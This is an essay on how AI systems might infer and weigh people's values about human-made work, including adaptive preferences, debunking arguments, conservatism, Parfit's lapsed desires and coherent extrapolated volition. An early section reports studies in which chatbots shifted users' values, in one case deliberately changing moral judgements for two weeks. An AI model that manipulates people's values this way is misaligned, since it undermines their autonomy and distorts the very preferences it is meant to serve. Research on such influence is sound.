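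AI systems can influence people without trying to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers had instructed the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any value. After each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people with different values and rated how similar each person was to them.

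Participants who had talked to a chatbot shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal over social interests, on a six-point scale, than those who had read the text. Most of the shift was towards self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power. The difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma, on which nobody had AI help. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the effect. Nobody asked participants about art or effort. Still, a system that asked people about their values straight after a conversation might mistake a passing shift for a lasting value.

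Deliberate influence can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks. This makes it less likely that watching people adapt to cheap AI work will reveal what they valued all along. If AI systems also recommend the work, answer questions about it and discuss it with buyers, those systems will cause some of the adaptation.

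### When words and money disagree

A system could infer whether people value human authorship from what they say or from what they pay, but the two may support different conclusions. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, many readers said they would pay more for a story by a human, but knowing that AI had written a story barely changed what they offered for it. A system might conclude from the statements that many people resemble Bruno, or from the payments that nearly everyone resembles Ada. However, the experiment could have missed a small difference in the payments.

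Suppose that a reader's statements imply a weight of 0.5 on human hours and their payments imply a weight of 0. The system has to combine the two, which requires a choice about how much each counts as evidence. If they count equally, the weight will be 0.25 and the AI work from the earlier example will be worth 9 × 0.75 = 6.75 points, more than the 6 points for the human work. If the statements count for four fifths of the total, the weight will be 0.4 and the AI work will be worth only 5.4 points. The system will recommend the human work if the statements count for more than two thirds, but the data don't determine how much they should count.

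Economists tend to trust payments more than statements, but people can also choose badly when real rewards are at stake. Sotala describes a game in which children know they will get the sweets from the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five sweets and so get the tray with two. A system that used only their choices would infer that they want fewer sweets. Similarly, a person addicted to a drug may buy it while wishing not to want it. Statements can be unreliable too, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

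What people pay and what they say may also measure different things. The price a reader will pay for one more story this evening measures what that story is worth to them. When the same reader says that human writing matters, they may mean that they want to live in a society that has writers, which a few cents from one person will not bring about. The reader can be sincere both in what they pay and in what they say. A system that chooses stories for the reader should probably give more weight to the payment, while one that advises a government on arts funding should give more weight to the statement.

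### Separating the features

The most direct remedy is to vary quality, effort and authorship independently. Researchers could offer songs of high or low quality, made in a long or short time, by a human or a machine, which would give them eight kinds of song to compare. They would need all eight if how much people value one feature depends on another, for example if people value long hours only when a human puts them in.

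Psychologists who study generosity have had a similar difficulty. In a common experiment, one person divides a fixed sum with a stranger. Up to an equal split, each extra dollar helps the stranger and narrows the gap between them, so a kind person and a person who dislikes inequality may give the same amount. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) instead let people choose between two random pairs of payoffs, with each player getting between 1 and 5. If the chooser gets 3 either way and the stranger gets either 3 or 5, a kind person gives the stranger 5 and a person who mainly dislikes inequality gives 3. With this wider range of choices, they found that people disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual finding.

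Such experiments are harder with art. Researchers can vary payoffs freely, but few participants would believe that a person composed a symphony in ten seconds, and telling them so would usually be a lie. If people pay more for a song that took longer to make, even when they can judge its quality directly, then working hours affect their choices. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, so the system can't conclude from the experiment alone whether this effect is a value or a bias.

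### Asking for reasons and staying unsure

A system could also ask people why they prefer human work. Sotala illustrates this with an old rule of American law that gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, the rule would have let any landowner forbid flights overhead. Congress made the airways public and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946, since the change opened up a new way to travel and took very little from landowners. A system that knew only that people preferred the old rule could not have worked out that the change made sense, because it would also have needed to know what the rule was for.

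The reasons people give for preferring human work also lead to different conclusions. Someone who buys handmade pots so that potters can earn a living might be equally happy with machine-made pots and a tax that supports potters, but someone who wants a pot that a person shaped would not. Questions such as "Would you still want it if the potter had another income?" and "Would you mind if you never found out?" could help separate these reasons. The answers are not fully reliable because people may not know their own reasons and can invent respectable ones. But they can suggest reasons that researchers had overlooked, such as sympathy for potters, and researchers can then test these in experiments.

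Until it has enough evidence to choose between explanations, a system can consider several at once. Suppose it thinks a buyer is equally likely to be like Ada or like Bruno, and measures their satisfaction on the same scale. AI work is worth 9 points to one and 4.5 to the other, an average of 6.75, while human work is worth 6 to either. Without asking, the system should therefore choose AI work. If it asked first and got an honest answer, it could give each buyer the better option, for an average of 7.5. Asking is therefore worth up to 0.75 points, and the system should ask unless the question would reduce the buyer's satisfaction by more than that.

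It can also learn from a single new choice. With σ at 1, Ada would take the AI work 95% of the time and Bruno 18% of the time. If the buyer takes it, the probability that the buyer is like Ada rises from 50% to 84%. People seem to judge one another in a similar way. In Stanley and colleagues' experiments, a model that assigned probabilities across a continuous range of motives and updated them after every choice matched participants' predictions better than models that sorted people into types.

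Uncertainty does not fully solve the problem, because the system's starting beliefs can determine what it does. Old purchases are equally probable whether the buyer is like Ada or like Bruno, so no number of them will change those beliefs. If the designer had set the initial probability of Ada at 25%, AI work would be worth an average of only 5.6 points and the system would choose human work. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) raises a similar problem for an approach in which the person works with the system and can actively clear up its doubts. Some ambiguity remains if they only ever work in one environment. A cautious system therefore has to ask about situations the buyer has not yet met, or let the buyer try them on a small scale.

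### Agreeing on norms instead

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences are the right target for alignment. They criticise the usual practice of combining many people's preferences into one, because it overlooks how much people's values differ and conflict. They also point out that when people compare two things, they often judge by a particular standard rather than by what they prefer overall. A judge in a drawing competition may give first prize to the most skilful picture but prefer a different one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align many AI systems, each with norms people have agreed on for its role, than align one powerful system with the preferences of all humanity.

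This could avoid some of the difficulty with Ada and Bruno. If both accept a rule that a picture library must label AI pictures truthfully and let customers filter them out, the library doesn't need to know how much either of them cares about labour. Ada loses almost nothing by the rule, and Bruno can find what he wants. The rule also works if Bruno's values change, since he can change the filter. The rule would not help a system that has to choose a single picture for a room they both use.

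Nobody can negotiate every decision an AI system makes. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems use quicker methods to approximate what the people affected would agree to, and spend more effort on decisions that justify it. But it assumes that agreements are for mutual benefit, which it measures by people's preferences or welfare, so preferences become relevant again, though less directly. To decide whether compulsory labels are worth what they cost the library, somebody still has to estimate how much Bruno would mind finding out that the picture on his wall took two seconds to make.

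Another proposal is to replace people's present preferences with the ones they would hold after learning the facts and thinking carefully. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help a person smoke if they do so only because they believe it does hardly any harm. If Bruno pays for long hours only because he believes they produce better pictures, correcting his belief should reveal what he really wants. If he knows the facts and still cares about the hours, the result depends on whether careful thought would change his mind. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that philosophers' methods for reaching such judgements remain vague and disputed. Two careful people could study the history of scarcity, and one might dismiss the love of labour as a habit while the other decided to keep it.

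## Which of these values should guide an abundant world

Suppose we used an AI system to find out exactly what everyone valued. We would learn that Ada cares only about the quality of a work, Bruno also cares about the hours spent making it, and Celia also wants what others can't have. We would still have to decide how much each value should count when, for example, a city chooses between paying muralists and letting AI design its walls for almost nothing. Bruno and Celia acquired their tastes when good work was slow to make and hard to get. Now that it is quick to make and easy to get, we might discount those tastes as leftovers or treat them like any others.

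### Sour grapes

In an old fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fox to question the idea that a policy is good if it gives people what they want. By that standard, withholding the grapes does the fox no harm. But he dislikes them only because he can't have them, so his dislike doesn't do much to justify withholding them. Elster called preferences *adaptive* when people unknowingly adjust them to what is available.

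Much of the praise of hard work has come from people who had no alternative. A weaver who had to work twelve hours a day in 1750 might have found it comforting to believe that idleness ruins people. Elster thought that people's preferences adapt to relieve the frustration of wanting the impossible, usually by making them think less of what they can't have. People can also reshape their wants deliberately, as the Stoics advised, and then they tend to find more to like in what they have. This suggests that a weaver's contempt for leisure is more suspect than delight in a well-made cloth. But Elster warned that we can usually tell the two kinds of preference apart only by knowing their history.

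One of his tests is easier to apply. If people want to do something and know they are free not to, necessity can't be the reason they want it. Cheap machine-made goods put many more people in this position. Someone who still prefers handwork when equally good machine work costs almost nothing may be influenced by advertising or habit, but not by a lack of choice.

Elster's argument also applies to tastes formed in abundance. A child who grows up where no potters are left, and thinks handmade bowls overrated, may be in the same position as the fox. Other people want things because they are hard to get, like the diners who came to love candlelight after gas had replaced it. Elster called such preferences counteradaptive and gave an example of how they can leave people worse off. Someone who always wants more of whichever good they have less of starts with ½ a unit of one and 1½ of another.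 They trade these for ¾ and ½, then ¼ and ¾, then ⅜ and ¼. Each trade gives them more of the good they were short of, but their total falls from 2 units to ⅝.

Elster argued that the Industrial Revolution could have been worthwhile even if it had raised people's hopes faster than their incomes and left them less satisfied than before. His reason was that people whose wants are their own may be better off than people resigned to their lot. Similarly, the end of scarcity could be good for people even if they miss the comfort of believing that toil is noble.

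### Values that have outlived their use

A *debunking argument* tries to undermine a value by explaining where it came from. Applied to labour, it claims that people came to admire hard work because it produced better tools and more food. They would have admired it for these reasons even if it had no worth in itself, so their admiration is not evidence of such worth. Since machines can now produce the tools and food, the original reason to admire labour has gone too.

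This reasoning removes some evidence that labour matters for its own sake, but it doesn't disprove it. The economist John Harsanyi thought only people's "true" preferences should count, meaning those they would have with full information and careful reasoning. Bruno's taste fails that test if it depends on a false belief about quality. Otherwise, learning how he acquired it reveals no mistake.

The argument also applies to values that few people would give up. Parents who loved their children kept more of them alive, which probably explains a good deal of parental love. If machines could keep every child safe and fed, that love would lose much of its original use, but hardly anyone would conclude that parents should stop loving their children. Ada's taste for quality has a similar history, since recognizing a well-made tool mattered when a bad one could ruin a harvest. Loss of function is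 therefore not a good enough reason to dismiss Bruno's taste while keeping Ada's.

A more reasonable test is whether people still endorse a value once they know how they came to have it. Someone who speaks Welsh only because of where they were born can love Welsh poetry without being troubled by that. Bruno could learn that his respect for labour began as a rule of thumb about quality and still be glad of that respect.

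He could also revise it. Ammann distinguishes replacing a value from refining it. Someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things refines that value when they come to think it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Bruno might decide that he had always admired the attention a person gave to the work, not the hours. That version suits an abundant world better, because drudgery earns no credit under it.

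### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He thought people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it has, and can also value it for its special relation to them. He added, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to their own aims.

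Bader (2013) reviews *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a collection that includes Cohen's essay, and treats the bias as extra value that a thing has because it exists. If an old bowl is worth 6 points and the bias adds 2, we should replace it only with a bowl worth more than 8. Bader points out that the new bowl will also get the bonus once it exists. Suppose it is worth 7. Before the replacement, we expect to lose 8 points and gain 7, so we should regret the prospect. Afterwards, we have lost 8 points and gained 9, so we should be glad. Bader concludes that Cohen would do better to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to give them extra value.

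If Cohen is right, the owner of a handmade bowl has a reason not to swap it for a better one. But his argument applies only to things that already exist, so it gives nobody a reason to make the next bowl by hand. Bradford's argument about the last Stradivarius has the same limit. Cohen's view might still protect an existing workshop or a village's pottery tradition, since these are also particular valuable things, and they survive only if people go on making pots.

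How long such protection should last depends on what justifies it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, justifies it on the grounds that people become attached to the things that make up their lives, and that breaking these attachments hurts. On that account, the reason to keep the village pottery weakens as the people who love it die, unless younger people grow attached to it too. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) observes that many of Cohen's examples don't need a special bias, because historical significance can itself give a thing final value. If so, the pottery's history would still matter after everyone had forgotten its founders.

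Cohen's third idea may apply to tastes as well as bowls. A drug that stopped Bruno from caring about labour would let him enjoy instant pictures more. He might still reasonably refuse it, because he doesn't regard his character as something to adjust whenever prices change.

### Wishes that lapse and wishes that are frustrated

If people stop caring about human work, whether anyone loses something when it disappears depends on the kind of desire they had for it. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. As an example of an unconditional desire, Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train, hearing her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed, while knowing that the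 feeling would soon pass. He wanted her to succeed even if he no longer cared by then.

Parfit also wanted Venice to survive after his death, when he would have no desires. A potter may similarly want people to be throwing pots in 2100, even if nobody then sees the point of it. This potter would not be comforted to hear that nobody will miss pottery, because a future in which everyone has happily forgotten it is what the potter wants to avoid. Someone who merely likes drinking from handmade mugs, however, would lose nothing if they stopped liking them before the mugs disappeared.

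It is less clear how much anyone owes to a desire that has gone. Parfit imagined spending fifty years raising money to save Venice, then losing interest, and asked whether the old desire was still a reason to contribute. He found it plausible that people may ignore a desire they lost because they changed their minds about what is worthwhile. But many desires fade without such a change. Parfit wanted to be a poet from the age of 7 to 24, then lost the desire, although he thought no less of poetry. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, attributes to Parfit the view that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about, and doubts the case for it. So the potter's wish for 2100 is a reason to act now, while the potter holds it, but perhaps a weak claim on people who don't share it.

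Abundance affects the four reasons for valuing effort in different ways. A buyer who wanted effort only as evidence of quality stops wanting it once quality no longer takes effort, so there is no reason to preserve labour for this buyer's sake.

Someone who values effort for its own sake may be frustrated if other people stop making it. But machines don't prevent anyone from working hard, and Nora can still walk up her mountain. Someone who values effort has a good claim to the time and space for it, but a much weaker claim that others should work hard when they don't want to.

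The wish for a connection to the person who made something has the best claim to survive. A mother who wants a letter from her son wants him to have written it, and a more eloquent letter by an AI system would not satisfy that wish. Scarcity doesn't explain the wish, because good letters were never scarce enough. She would probably also be dismayed to learn that in ten years she would no longer care who wrote his letters, which suggests that she wants him to write them even if she stops caring. The wish is also easy to satisfy, since the son only has to write.

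The wish for exclusivity doesn't lapse either. When one-carat diamonds become common, some buyers want two carats.

### Whether exclusivity should count

The desire for exclusivity is a special case because it can be satisfied only if other people go without. The utilitarian Harsanyi judged societies by how well they satisfied people's preferences, but he left out preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our duties to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another.

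The earlier example of Ann, Ben and Carla, who wants the print most, shows why it matters whether the pleasure of exclusion counts. Suppose that copies cost nothing and a dollar means the same to everyone. The total benefit is $50 if all three get a print, but $56 if Carla goes without and the other two greatly enjoy having what she wants. Somebody who counts every preference should therefore deny Carla a free print. If the pleasure of exclusion doesn't count, leaving her out produces only $20, the value of the prints themselves to Ann and Ben, so everyone should get one.

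One reply is that pleasure is good whatever its source, so Ann and Ben's pleasure should count and Carla's disappointment should count against it. A follower of Harsanyi can answer that Carla's loss does not outweigh their gain in this example, yet it still seems wrong to leave her out. Another reply is that Harsanyi contradicts himself, because he also held that a person's own preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for that person. He answered that the moral community excludes the hostile part of an envious person's personality while still including the person.

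Hostile preferences are also hard to identify. A runner who wants to win a race wants everyone else to lose, but few people would call that malicious. Harsanyi acknowledged that moral philosophy still needed a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* defines antisocial preferences by a willingness to make others worse off even if one ends up worse off too. That fits someone who would pay to stop Carla from getting the print, but not someone who is merely pleased to own one of the few copies.

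A useful test is whether Ann would mind if Carla stopped wanting the print. If Ann wants a picture that is hers alone, as a couple might want a ring unlike any other, she loses nothing when Carla loses interest. If the print becomes less valuable to Ann, as it would in Imas and Madarász's model, then she was enjoying Carla's frustration. Wanting a unique picture harms nobody, and machines can satisfy that wish cheaply by making every picture different. Wanting Carla to go without fits Harsanyi's description of envy and malice much better.

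The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would draw the line elsewhere. He argues that social decisions should ignore people's preferences about other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious, except where those preferences affect their own happiness. Ignoring kind preferences avoids counting a benefit once for the person who receives it and again for each well-wisher. By this reasoning, Ann's mere preference that Carla go without would not count, but any happiness Ann got from it would.

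Harsanyi's line seems better for deciding whether to keep something scarce on purpose, because otherwise the people who most enjoy others' disappointment would have the strongest claim to limit supply. Limited editions could still be allowed for a reason unrelated to Ann's enjoyment, which is that selling them may pay for an artist's next picture.

### Advice from a better-informed self

So far, the case for keeping a value has depended partly on whether people would endorse it on reflection. The American philosopher Peter Railton gave a precise account of such endorsement in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who reasons perfectly and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to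 want clear fluids, so on this account clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

Lonnie-Plus must say what he would want if he were in Lonnie's place, not what he wants for himself. He already has all the information, so he has no use for more, but he could still want Lonnie to learn more. Bruno-Plus would know how every picture was made and how Bruno would feel after ten years of instant pictures. He might advise Bruno to keep caring about labour, or to stop.

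In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to everyone at once. He proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B. Harder cases require guesses about how people would change as they learned and talked to one another. Yudkowsky wanted the system to act where these improved versions of people agree, and to leave options open where they don't.

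Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong and clear preference among 10% of people might block a weak and confused one among 60%. A minority who cared deeply about human craft could therefore stop an indifferent majority from letting it disappear.

Both proposals assume that reflection leads to one definite answer. Suppose that Bruno reflects today, after a lifetime in which good pictures took weeks to make, and concludes that labour matters. Suppose also that if he reflected after thirty years of instant pictures, he would conclude that it doesn't, even though he would know the same facts and reason equally well.

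Railton hoped that full information would largely settle what people want, since people who come to share beliefs tend to come to share desires. But he acknowledged that this assumes a lot, including that the order in which people learn things makes no difference in the end. If Bruno hears about sweatshops before he hears about master potters, he may end up with a different view of labour than if he hears about them in the reverse order. Railton also noted that making someone fully informed might disturb the wants we were trying to discover.

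*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an online forum post, argues that people have no values apart from their circumstances, and that being able to buy meat in a supermarket changes the value of hunting. One commenter replied that the improved selves are advisers, so their own tastes needn't matter. A person can recommend a film they don't want to see again. This is a good answer when the adviser knows who the advice is for. Bruno might be right to keep his taste today and right to be without it later, just as milk is bad for Lonnie but fine for a healthy traveller.

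The answer does not help with decisions that determine which Bruno will exist. If schools stop teaching crafts, more people will grow up like the later Bruno, and an adviser to either version would start from that version's tastes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes a system that starts from the people who exist when it runs. Those people would be shaped by scarcity if it ran now, but by abundance if it waited fifty years.

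Bruno's later verdict is not necessarily better, even though he has seen more by then. Parfit pointed out that people can lose good ideals as well as gain them, and that many poets make worse and worse selections of their own poems as they age. He thought that assuming people grow wiser was no safer, in general, than assuming they become corrupted.

Elster would give more weight to people who had tried both ways of life. Those who prefer city life, or country life, wherever they are have probably learned something, while those who prefer whichever they are currently living have only adapted. People who were already adults when AI made good work easy to produce are unusually well placed to compare the two worlds, although few of them chose when to switch. Elster also saw a drawback in too much experiment. He thought people who had to move between town and country every second year might be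 better informed but would have less character of their own.

Although the verdicts differ, there is a case for protecting what would be hard to recover. Yudkowsky thought that a system should need much stronger evidence to push people towards something than to stop them from destroying it. He imagined that our distant, wiser selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to keep the cheesecakes we have, though not to fill our lives with cheesecake today. If a society keeps training some potters, later generations can still decide that they don't want any, but if the last teachers die without pupils, anyone who wants the craft back will have to work it out from films, written instructions and old pots. Keeping a few workshops open costs little compared with making everyone buy handmade bowls, and it doesn't require Ada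 to agree with Bruno.
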